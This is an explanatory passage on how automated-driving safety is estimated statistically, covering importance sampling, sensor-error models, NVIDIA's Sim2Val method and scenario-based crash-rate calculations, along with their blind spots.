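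These savings depend on knowing which scenarios to sample. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail when the test distribution does not cover the target distribution well. If the test never includes a cyclist riding the wrong way, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and the results will not show the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator with a proven error limit for a finite number of samples. This limit accounts for random sampling error but not for errors in the traffic model.

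Setting the weights also requires knowing how likely each error or movement is. Warner and colleagues assumed, without measuring the lorry's sensors, that errors follow a bell curve around the true position, with a typical lengthwise size of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a sensor within this specification should be at least as safe. Their model includes errors in the other vehicle's position but not failures to detect the vehicle at all, which can affect both the planner and the checker.

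*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method from NVIDIA, combines a small number of road tests with a large number of simulated ones. It runs the same scenes on the road and in simulation to measure how well the results agree. If the two sets of results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the road estimate falls to as little as 1 − ρ² of its original value. At best, engineers need about a fifth of the road tests with a correlation of 0.9, and 91% of them with a correlation of 0.3. The method estimates averages, such as the typical time to collision. Crashes are rare extremes, which Luo and colleagues say need separate work, as do known types of failure.

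Simulating long stretches of uneventful driving is wasteful, so engineers often start each run just before something goes wrong. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* starts from a given hazardous scenario and simulates the next few seconds. Even then, millions of runs with the full driving software take so long that the framework recommends rare-event sampling. The overall crash rate is the sum over all scenarios of each one's frequency times its chance of ending in a crash. If a sharp cut-in happens once in 100 hours and one in 100,000 ends in a crash, cut-ins contribute one crash per ten million hours.

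Simulation can estimate the chance of a crash in each scenario, but the list of scenarios and their frequencies have to come from real-world driving data. A scenario that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the overall risk estimate. If the list had no flooded road with a 40 mph limit, the estimate would have been the same whether or not the vehicle drove into the water.
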